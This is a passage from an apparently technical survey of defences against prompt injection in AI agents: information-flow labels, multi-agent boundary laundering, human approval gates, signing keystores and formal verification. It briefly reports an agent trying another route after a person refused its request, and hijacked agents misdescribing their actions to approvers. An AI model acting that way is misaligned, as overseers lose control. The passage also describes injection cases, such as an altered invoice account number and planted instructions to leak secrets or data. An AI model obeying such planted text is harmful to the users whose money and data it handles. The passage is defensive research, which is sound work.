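Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled the variables better, the difference was 16 points. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3 points fewer tasks than the basic agent when both used o1, and 23.7 points fewer when both used GPT-4o. But a firm that now runs an unprotected agent would care more about the total drop with GPT-4o, from 84.3% of tasks completed without protection to 50.0% with full protection.

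The zeros depend on the policies and on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected the discrepancies by hand and excluded cases where the policy had blocked the call or permitted the action, or where the attack changed only some text. They also labelled as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack targets, so the labels could hardly have missed one. In a real deployment, developers have to guess which fields attackers will use. The tests also did not enforce the restricted answer formats, so they provide no evidence about that part of the design.

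Newer results suggest that CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They set no policies on the data, so this loss comes from having to plan ahead, not from blocked calls.

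Girrens and Wang tested SPA with its label checks off and on, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. Turning the checks on reduced AgentDojo task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% and successful attacks from four in 949 to none. The checks rejected about 53% of runs, mostly because a plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted input. A better model probably can't prevent many of these rejections when the task itself requires such a step.

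### The altered account number

Failure B is one of those tasks. The attacker has changed only the account number in Acme's email, and Dana expects her agent to take the number from there. Even if CaMeL's planning model wrote the right program for her request, the program would still pay the attacker. Girrens and Wang open their paper with nearly the same case, an invoice from a company also called Acme with an attacker's account number in it. Having another model extract the number doesn't help, because the join rule treats anything extracted from an untrusted email as untrusted too.

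| Source of the account number | Label | Policy requires a trusted account | Policy accepts an untrusted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's genuine email | U | payment blocked | Acme is paid |
| The altered email | U | payment blocked | the attacker is paid |
| The firm's supplier record | T | Acme is paid | Acme is paid |

The genuine and altered emails have the same label, so a policy based on labels alone must either block both payments or allow both. FIDES failed several banking tasks of this kind. Costa and colleagues say it failed them "as intended", because the agent had to read a file and act on its contents.

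Endorsement, an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, can allow a blocked action to proceed. It changes only the data's label, so its value depends on the reason for it. If Dana's firm endorsed every account number in a valid format, the block would not prevent failure B. Costa and colleagues mention a system that might mark a document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but warn against relying too much on such detectors. A classifier that looks for injected instructions would find none in failure B. Dana could endorse the number herself, but she probably doesn't remember Acme's real one.

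The supplier record contains the missing information. Dana named Acme in her request, so the agent can look up the account without using anything from the email. The last steps of the program become:

```
account = supplier_record("Acme").account
amount  = endorse(invoice.amount, only_if="amount <= 2000")
transfer("Acme", account, amount)
```

The amount still comes from the email and still needs endorsement, but here the condition justifies endorsing it because Dana set the limit herself. An attacker who alters the email can make the firm pay Acme 2,000 euros instead of 1,900, or stop the payment by asking for too much, but can't direct the money elsewhere. Girrens and Wang propose two ways to recover some of the tasks that SPA rejects: endorsement after an explicit check like this one, and separate integrity requirements for each argument.

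The name used for the look-up has to be trusted as well. If the agent took the payee's name from the email, an attacker could substitute another supplier on the firm's books, perhaps one the attacker owns. The look-up would then return that supplier's real account number. SPA's labels cover this case because a tool's result takes on the labels of its inputs.

The firm could also compare the two numbers and hold the payment if they differ. This would reveal the attack, and it would also help when Acme really has changed banks and the record is out of date. In either case, somebody would have to phone Acme on a number that didn't come from the email.

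This works only if the record is independent of the email. If a clerk copied the attacker's number into the record from a forged invoice, the record's T label is wrong. Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed integrity label that would expose this by listing everyone who could have contributed to the data. Joining labels takes the union of their lists. The label on an entry confirmed by the finance team would list only that team, while the label on an entry copied from an email would also list the email's sender. If a new supplier has no record, the labels block the payment until someone creates one.

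### Label creep

Labels only become more restrictive, so over a long task they tend to spread until they block harmless work, a problem called label creep. If Dana's agent opens one newsletter in the morning without hiding its contents, every later step in that session is labelled untrusted.

Developers can try to contain the spread by dividing work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated thousands of random tasks, with 20 tool calls each in most experiments, and divided the calls among five agents connected in various networks. Some calls introduced a "sensitive" label. Any agent that received labelled data, even just to pass it on, kept the label for the rest of the task. They measured the share of calls that introduced the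 label or ran while the agent had it.

Direct connections between agents reduced the share of labelled calls, because the label didn't spread to agents that only relay messages. With four sensitive calls, this share was about 5 percentage points higher in a star network, where everything passes through a central agent, than in an ideal network with exactly the connections the task needed. It was about 4 points higher in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. A network connecting every agent to every other matched the ideal. Across nine networks, the correlation between the density of connections and the share of labelled calls reached −0.96.

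Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it created more connections to monitor. A fully connected network of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 connections, so going from 5 agents to 20 increases the number from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread without adding connections.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss, and that developers also need controlled ways to remove labels. This conclusion was partly built into the simulation, which had no way to remove a label and counted every sensitive call as a loss. When 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the share of calls lost can't fall below 50%, however the agents are arranged. The simulation also ran no language model and blocked no actual tasks, so it shows how labels spread but not how much work a firm would lose.

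### Microsoft's release

In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. One report ends with an instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. Even if the model obeys, the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, because the file's contents carry a "private" label and the comment tool accepts only public data.

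Microsoft lists four limitations:

- Developers have to label each data source themselves, and the software treats the output of any tool they forget as trusted and public.
- Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text.
- A request for approval concerns the whole tool call and doesn't show the user the full reasoning behind the labels.
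- The model that reads hidden data answers one question at a time and can't use tools.

Trusting unlabelled tools by default seems the most dangerous of these. If a developer forgot to label Dana's mail tool, Acme's email would enter the context as trusted, and both checks would pass in failure A. Nothing would look wrong, because missing labels never block legitimate work. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled tools as untrusted instead, so that a forgotten label would make the agent refuse too much. Developers would find that mistake quickly, though some might respond by marking everything as trusted.

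### Data kept between tasks

An agent with a memory can read an email in one task and act on it in another. In Girrens and Wang's example, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch the Acme invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the software saves the details without their "untrusted" label, the agent retrieves the attacker's account number on Tuesday as if it were ordinary data. Any summary the agent writes of Monday's conversation needs the label too.

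SPA stores the value, its label and a short description separately. The planning model receives only the description, which an earlier planning step wrote before any tool ran. On Tuesday it can tell from the description that an invoice is stored, and include it in the plan without reading the contents. When the plan retrieves the invoice, Monday's label comes with it, and the check blocks payment to the account number in the invoice.

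To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When an earlier step had stored the result that a later one needed, SPA retrieved it 95.4% of the time with the label checks off and 89.9% with them on. The checks again reduced the share of tasks completed, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

Successful attacks fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and SPA had rejected the plan in two of the remaining successes. But the attacks weren't designed to lie dormant in memory, and only 0.6% succeeded even when the planning model could read all the stored data and the checks were off. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well SPA would resist an attacker who planned for the delay.

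### Several agents

Data can also lose its label when it passes between agents. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this for CaMeL. They used CaMeL to protect a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, then asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

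The database agent and the coordinator handled the entry correctly, and neither of their planning models received it. But the coordinator's program added the summary to the message "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and the notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model received the injected instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

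They also prove that boundary laundering can happen beyond this example. In any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data, some user instruction will lead to boundary laundering if the agents are flexible enough to include one tool's result in a request to another agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, so such data has to go in the variables. These keep their labels, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read them. In Dana's case, the coordinator would send a payment agent the message "Pay the invoice" and put the account number and amount in the variables.

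In a version of AgentDojo with several agents per task, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, averaged over five models. With CaMeL in each agent, 0.2% succeeded, all through boundary laundering, and with multi-CaMeL none did. There were 949 attacks per model, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for each model. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without these defences, which suggests the attacks were not very strong. The completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL in each agent.

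The software inherits a gap from CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss the influence of a branch that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets a note to "pay this week" and changes it to "pay today" if Acme's email says the bill is urgent. If the email doesn't say that, the note keeps its original text and its trusted label, even though the email determined which text it has. The interpreter could then allow the note in a message to another agent.

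Multi-CaMeL wouldn't stop failure B in the configuration Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, because they set no policies on the data. The attacker's account number would reach the payment agent with the correct label, but nothing would check that label before the transfer. A policy requiring a trusted account would block the transfer, as long as the number kept its label. Agents can also communicate through shared files. If the mail agent saved the number in a spreadsheet that the payment agent read with an unlabelled tool, Microsoft's release would treat the number as trusted.

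## Human approval as evidence of authority

If Acme is a new supplier, a policy that requires a trusted account number blocks its first payment even when the invoice is genuine. Many agent systems send such cases to a person, who can find out things the software can't, for instance by phoning Acme. A person may also have authority the agent lacks. Dana, for example, could approve an invoice above her agent's limit.

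The gate then treats her approval as evidence that somebody with enough authority wants this payment. The strength of that evidence depends on how two probabilities compare:

R = P(approval | she wants the payment) / P(approval | she does not want it)

An approval is strong evidence if R is large, but if R is 1, the approval is equally likely whether or not the action was authorised, so it carries no information. R can fall to 1 if the agent can produce the approval itself or if Dana approves whatever appears on her screen.

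### What an approval must contain

Suppose Dana's phone shows "Your agent wants to make a payment" and she taps "yes". Her tap doesn't establish which payment she meant, so a hijacked agent could use it for a different one. European rules for remote payments prevent this with "dynamic linking". The payer must see the amount and the payee, the authorisation code must depend on both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends this principle to every argument of a tool call.

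| What the record contains | In Dana's case | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact operation | 1,900 euros from the firm's current account to a given account number | the agent changes the account after she approves |
| What she saw | the payee, account number and amount on her screen | she approves a misleading description of the payment |
| Who approved | Dana, who may pay suppliers up to 50,000 euros | a colleague with no authority over payments approves |
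| An expiry time | ten minutes from now | the agent uses October's approval in November |
| A number that works once | one transfer | the agent pays twice, as in failure D |

Product manager Vivek Vuppala says in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that the service carrying out the action should recheck the approver's authority, because people change jobs while requests are waiting.

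Many agent-building toolkits don't meet these requirements by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and were able to test eight approval mechanisms for whether an approval covered the exact arguments of the call. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed someone to change the agent's action after a person had approved it. The gate can prevent this by storing the call when it asks for approval and then executing the stored call instead of whatever the agent submits next.

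### Approvals that the agent cannot produce

If the agent asks for confirmation in its own chat window and accepts a "yes" typed there, anything that can write to the chat, including a hijacked agent, can approve the payment. A hijacked agent would approve every payment the attacker wanted, so R would be about 1 no matter how carefully Dana read her messages.

A passkey, which is a private key that signs only after a gesture such as a fingerprint, changes this. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, the gate computes a hash h of the complete call and sends the phone a challenge, which in simplified form is

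c = H(h, approval number, random number)

Dana's phone displays the payment and signs c when she approves with her fingerprint. The gate verifies the signature with her public key, marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. A hijacked agent can request an approval but can't sign one, and a signature for one payment isn't valid for another.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design, not yet built, in which the agent also has a hardware key. Each request the agent signs states whether the action falls under a standing mandate or has a person's specific approval. If a person has approved the action, the request includes their passkey signature over the request's hash, so the bank can check the approval without trusting the agent's software. The approver can use their own phone even if the agent runs in a distant data centre.

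The phone signs the challenge but doesn't display it, so Dana relies on the web page that shows her the payment. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to prove that their gate executes only what the person approved. The proof assumes that the person decides from the facts on the page and not from the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register the first passkey in that person's name, and that the page shows the payment the phone is about to sign. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

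Even with all three, Dana could approve failure B, because she wouldn't recognise that the account number on her screen was wrong. This system's page does flag first-time recipients, which would help if the firm had paid Acme before.

### Signing a file known in advance

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, study agents that sign documents and code changes. At Huawei, they built a system that keeps the signing key in a hardware keystore, a chip or device that returns signatures but never releases the key. Because the agent can't read the key, an injected instruction can't make the agent leak it. However, the keystore signs any request that arrives in a valid session, so an attacker who controls the agent can get signatures without stealing the key, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

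Sambrook and Sovio therefore put four layers of checks in front of the keystore, which is the fifth layer. The first two register the agent and open a short session containing the user's original request, which the agent can't alter. The third applies fixed rules, and the fourth uses a model and sometimes a person.

In the simplest case, an operator has already reviewed a code change and wants the agent only to apply and sign it. Before the agent reads anything, the operator's software computes a hash of the approved file and registers it through a command that the agent can't call. The third layer later refuses to sign unless

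SHA-256(submitted file) = SHA-256(approved file)

The comparison takes less than a millisecond, and it makes no difference how an attacker persuaded the agent to submit another file.

To test this, Sambrook and Sovio combined three signing tasks with four attacks and ran each combination four times on each of three models, for 144 runs in total. They told the models to follow every instruction they encountered. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of runs without the protections and in none with them. With the key in hardware but the other layers switched off, 22.2% of attempts to have a different file signed succeeded, so a hardware key alone gives little protection against misuse. The full system also completed every legitimate task that the models attempted. Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model that resisted almost every attack unaided.

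Zero successes in 144 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%. The hash comparison is a better reason for confidence than the tests, because it would stop a substituted file in any number of runs. But the comparison establishes only that the file is the approved one, so if the reviewer missed a flaw, the keystore still signs the flawed file.

The same method could protect a payment. Sambrook and Sovio suggest committing to the recipient and amount before the agent reads an invoice. Dana could commit to the account number of a supplier the firm already pays, which would prevent failure B. She can't do this if Acme is a new supplier whose account number appears only in the invoice.

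### Signing a file the agent writes

An agent that has to find a bug, fix it and sign the result has no approved hash to compare, because the fixed file doesn't exist until the agent has read the code and written it. Dana's agent is in the same position with a new supplier, so the decision passes to the fourth layer here too.

A second model judges the action from the user's original request and a short description that includes the tool, the file's name and size, and the start of its hash. To keep injected prose away from the judge, the system doesn't give it the file's contents or the agent's explanation. If the judge objects, the system refuses to sign. If it approves or is unsure, a person must still approve, because nobody registered a hash. The system refuses if the person doesn't answer in time. A known file also goes to a person if the agent has fetched a web page during the session.

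Sambrook and Sovio tested the judge alone, without the person or the hash check. The attacker tried to get a different file signed. Each percentage below comes from 30 runs with one model.

| User's request | Attacker's file | Attacks that succeeded without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names `contract.txt` | `appendix_b.txt` | 90.0% and 90.0% | 0% and 0% |
| Names `contract.txt` | `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | 76.7% and 73.3% | 80.0% and 66.7% |
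| Names no file | `appendix_b.txt` | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The judge blocked none of the 60 runs in which the attacker's file had a plausible name. Its decision rested only on the name, which the agent chooses. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the judge can spare people some obvious cases but that the guarantee has to come from the person. The judge also adds about a second to each signature, and their single local copy handled fewer than one request per second.

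Requiring a person's approval cut the attack success rate from 86.7% on one model and 100% on another to zero on both. But no person took part. The approval requests timed out, and the system treats a timeout as a refusal. In the tests of legitimate work, the software approved such requests automatically. The results therefore show that the system holds an unknown file until it gets an answer, but not that a person would answer correctly. The judge had approved all the blocked requests, so a real approver would have had to notice the attack without its help.

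An approver could do better by reading the finished file and then approving its hash. The keystore would again sign only the file the approver had read, and the remaining weakness would be that they might not read it carefully.

### How carefully people approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 production systems that pause for approval, most of them before every command or call. A coding agent can easily make hundreds of calls in a session.

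Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work in a prepared coding environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

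The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands and at most 100% of safe ones, so R, the ratio of the approval rate for safe commands to the rate for dangerous ones, was at most 1/0.864, or about 1.16. After 50 requests, it was at most about 1.05. An approval given under these conditions is very weak evidence that a command is safe, even if the person signs it with a passkey.

Auto Mode, the automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have caught only six more. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, and testers may take less care when they know the code isn't theirs. An outside researcher has also repeatedly bypassed Auto Mode with attacks he designed.

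People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, an estimate based on the differences and totals Yan reports. The actions concerned everyday matters such as spending money or deleting messages, and 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

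Coding agents often ask people to approve a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests and then watched the agent try another way to do the same thing.

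A hijacked agent can also misdescribe what it is about to do. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this on AgentDojo with an approver who always compared the request with the task. The attack success rate was 54% when the agent wrote the description and 3% when trusted code generated it from the actual call. For a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the rate stayed at 54% even with the trusted description, until they removed the explanation from the page.

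Kodathala and colleagues also used 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the actual call. When they saw the call, they also wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study tested no people, so it is unclear how much showing the actual call would help someone who has already reviewed dozens of requests that day.

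### Asking less often

A system can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only when fixed rules can't settle the case. FIDES does this with its labels, but its planning model isn't given the rules and sometimes breaks them unnecessarily. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduces PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model each tool's rules and the current label of its context. Before the model reads hidden text, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

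PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once instead of approving each later action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one request instead of ten.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action. Request counts are totals over all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Approval requests | Tasks completed with no request |
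|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With a second model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approval requests and FIDES needed 36.8, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of simple tasks on simulated websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approval requests and blocked every attack.

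These figures assume that the user answers every request correctly. Endorsing an email that lists ten jobs is riskier than approving one of them, because the agent will also trust any instruction an attacker has slipped into the list. The label checks address only attacks, so they don't catch an agent that misunderstands a harmless request. Developers also ask for approval to catch those mistakes.

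Standing rules, an alternative to deciding on each action, worked badly in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group's rate of blocking excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided each time. Receiving fewer requests did not make the group more careful. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

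Software can also predict whether a user would approve a request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted users' decisions about sharing data with 94.4% accuracy in the cases where it was confident. The paper also reports that people tend to grant agents more access than the agents need, so a model that predicts their decisions well will also approve too much access.

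A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, makes many approval requests unnecessary because most mistakes inside it do no lasting harm. OpenAI's Codex can approve actions inside its sandbox automatically and ask the user only when an action would cross the boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, since someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also can't contain a bank transfer, which has to take effect outside it.

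### Which actions deserve a request

Approval does seem to become automatic when a coding agent asks about every command, but people may still be a useful check. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some plans are surely rejected for quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people do read a request when it comes rarely and concerns something they can judge. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

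Approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and within the approver's ability to check. It should supplement fixed limits, because a hijacked agent has no reason to stop asking after a refusal. Even when Kodathala and colleagues allowed only one open request per session and locked the agent out after three refusals, repeated requests succeeded in 45 to 60% of simulated attempts.

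Dana's firm could let the agent pay accounts already in its supplier record without asking her, up to the limit she set, and involve her only when an account is new. Even then, she might press an "approve" button out of habit. The software could prevent that by asking her to phone Acme, on a number that didn't come from the email, and type in the account number she hears. Ordinary code can then stop the payment if that account number differs from the one the agent is about to pay.

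## What formal verification can prove when outputs are open-ended

Engineers can check a simple comparison of two account numbers by reading the code. For larger systems, they can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input the assumptions allow. A proof about Dana's agent could therefore rule out payments above her limit, whatever an attacker writes in an email. Proving that the agent does what she wants is harder, because somebody would first have to state precisely what that is.

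### Proofs about the model, the software and the policy

Claims that an agent is "provably secure" can concern different parts of the system.

| Part | A claim someone might prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | No email can make the model propose a transfer to an account outside the supplier record | The supplier record is wrong |
| The surrounding software | No transfer reaches the bank unless the gate has permitted it | The gate permits the wrong transfers |
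| The policy | The rules never permit more than 2,000 euros in total | The software doesn't apply the rules |

Nobody has come close to proving such a claim about a large language model, so the existing proofs concern the software and the policy.

Proofs about policies are the most routine. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, cite the example of Cedar, whose developers translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver and have computer-checked proofs about the engine that evaluates them. To verify Dana's limit, the solver would look for a request r that satisfies

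permitted(r) ∧ spent(r) + amount(r) > 2,000

If it proves that no such request exists, the limit holds for every possible request. The proof covers only the policy, so it doesn't show that the transfer tool calls Cedar or gives it accurate figures.

### Rice's theorem and code that an agent writes

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason why nobody can verify an agent. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. A similar argument covers the actions a program takes. Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever forward Dana's mailbox. Take a program P that doesn't touch her mail, and add one line after it:

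```
run(P)
forward_mailbox()
```

The combined program forwards the mailbox exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine, for every program P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The theorem applies to the scripts an agent writes, since these can be arbitrary programs. But it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker that rejects any program it can't decide can still verify many others, although it will reject some harmless ones. Developers can also restrict the language. The short program that CaMeL's planning model might write for Dana has no loops, so a tool can examine each branch in turn.

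A fixed model with a limited input length is a different case, because it has only finitely many inputs. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, the number of full-length inputs is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the question is decidable, because somebody could in principle try every input, but there are too many inputs to try in practice. A large number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and engineers prove such circuits correct by reasoning about their structure. But nobody knows how to reason about the structure of a large language model in this way.

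*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) infers from "the undecidability of continuous model behavior" that a model under attack must be able to reach an unsafe state. This doesn't follow, because undecidability means that no general method answers the question for every system. It doesn't determine the answer for any particular system. A model that replied "no" to everything, for example, would never reach an unsafe state.

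A gate can decide whether to allow a single structured tool call despite Rice's theorem and the number of possible inputs. When the agent proposes a transfer of 1,900 euros, the gate looks up a few values and compares them, a procedure that always finishes. It doesn't have to predict what the model would do with other emails. If the call contains a script, Rice's theorem matters again, and the gate has to check the script's effects as they happen.

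### A verified language for agents

The most thorough proof so far concerns the software around the model. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference for every program written in LLMbda, their small programming language for agents. A program can send a prompt, receive a reply, copy a conversation to try something separately, or clear it. Every value carries a label, and the interpreter calculates the label of each result. The model may reply with code, which the interpreter runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. Code the model writes after reading Acme's email is therefore untrusted from the start.

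The theorem compares two runs that have the same trusted inputs but different untrusted ones, such as a genuine and an altered email. Because models choose tokens at random, it compares probabilities. Let μ(q) be the probability that the first run finishes with trusted result q, and ν(q) the same for the second run. The probabilities in a run can add up to less than 1, because a label check may block the run or the program may never finish. The theorem guarantees that

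Σ_q max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1

The following invented cases show what this condition allows.

| With the genuine email | With the altered email | Sum | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% pays Acme, 10% stops | 60% pays Acme, 40% stops | 0.9 | yes |
| 90% pays Acme, 10% stops | 60% pays the attacker, 40% stops | 1.5 | no |
| 50% pays Acme, 50% stops | 50% pays the attacker, 50% stops | 1.0 | yes |

The condition allows some influence on whether a run finishes, and it becomes weaker the more often runs stop without finishing. But Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two sets of results is at most the average probability of stopping. If both runs always finish, their trusted results must have exactly the same probabilities.

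The proof uses a second way of running programs, which skips any step as soon as its label becomes untrusted and substitutes a dummy value. This version can't depend on the email, so it gives the same probabilities for both runs. It is also at least as likely as the real version to reach each trusted result, so its probabilities are an upper limit on those of both real runs, and they add up to at most 1.

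A computer checked the proofs in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and the theorems are about that interpreter. This matters because small gaps in such software can undo a guarantee. CaMeL, for example, reruns a failed program from an outer loop that its labels don't cover. Each attempt can reveal one bit (whether the policy blocked it), and Garby and colleagues point out that enough attempts could reveal a whole secret. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the labelled program. Their test agent therefore tests its code on invented data until it works, and only then runs it on the real data.

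The guarantee has several assumptions:

- The developer has labelled every source correctly and put a label check in front of every consequential tool.
- The program doesn't endorse untrusted data.
- The data sources behave as the program models them, since the theorems don't cover the real bank or mail server.
- Each reply from the model depends only on the conversation sent to it and fresh randomness. A provider that carried information over from one conversation to another would break this assumption.

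If a program endorses untrusted text, meaning it treats the text as trusted, that text can influence trusted results. But a separate theorem shows that endorsing text, such as an email, still can't make confidential data public.

Garby and colleagues ran their agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models and let it use endorsement. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. This is essentially failure B, the altered account number. The theorem still held, because the agent's program had endorsed the file. Without endorsement, the label check blocked the attack, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The share completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. These differences are uncertain because there were only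 16 tasks.

### Types as policies

*Language-Based Agent Control* bases its guarantee on the type system of an existing programming language, Haskell. The agent has to write its actions as a Haskell program, in which types record what kind of data each value is and what effects each piece of code may have. If the types don't fit, a type checker rejects the program before it runs.

Dana's firm could express a rule about account numbers in two lines:

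```
lookupSupplier :: Name -> Pay (Confirmed Account)
transfer       :: Confirmed Account -> Euros -> Pay ()
```

The first line declares a function that takes a supplier's name and returns a confirmed account. The second declares that a transfer needs a confirmed account and an amount. If `lookupSupplier` is the only function that can produce a confirmed account, a program that passes an account number from an email to `transfer` fails the check. The label `Pay` limits the program to payment operations, so it can't send mail. The rule would stop failure B if the supplier record was correct.

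The paper tested a similar rule for bibliographies, under which an agent could write only entries it had fetched from a publication database. None of that agent's 925 citations had false details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an agent that wrote citations itself. The rule guarantees that an entry came from the database, but not that it is relevant.

The main theorem is that any property Haskell guarantees for well-typed programs also holds for programs that call an agent, provided the type checker approves each piece of generated code before it runs. The proof replaces every call to the agent with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the reply and runs it. The result is an ordinary Haskell program that makes the same tool calls, so the existing guarantee applies. The replacement also works when generated code calls another agent, because the proof assumes a limit on how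 deeply such calls can nest.

This guarantee also holds only if the type system is sound, which means excluding the parts of Haskell that let a program bypass type checking. The rest of the application must be written in the same language, and the library must express the intended rule. If someone added a function to the library that turned any number into a confirmed account, every program that used it would still pass the type checker.

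A type checker avoids the obstacle in Rice's theorem by rejecting some harmless programs. It would reject a program with a forbidden command after the condition "if 1 is greater than 2", even though the command could never run. The label rules that the paper tested also block legitimate work. To simulate the worst case, the researchers made agents carry out any injected instruction they read. No attack succeeded in 735 runs with each of four models when the rules were on, compared with up to 42% when they were off. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rules cut completed tasks from 557 to 312.

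The paper calls this security deterministic and "not a statistical quantity", which is reasonable for attacks the rules cover, as long as the assumptions hold. The runs then mainly test whether the researchers implemented the rules correctly. AgentDojo's scoring flagged 29 runs as successful attacks, but the researchers read each one and excluded them because the agent had only visited a fixed web address.

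### A "proof" that records an approval

The word "proof" can also mean something much weaker. He and Yu, who work at OpenKedge.io, propose giving an agent no standing permissions. It would instead get authority for each important action from a "Justification Proof", a structured record of the proposed action, the relevant facts, the policy applied, the assessed risk and the widest permission allowed. Several evaluators examine the record separately, and a rule combines their verdicts. If the combined verdict is approval, a broker issues a short-lived credential no wider than the record allows.

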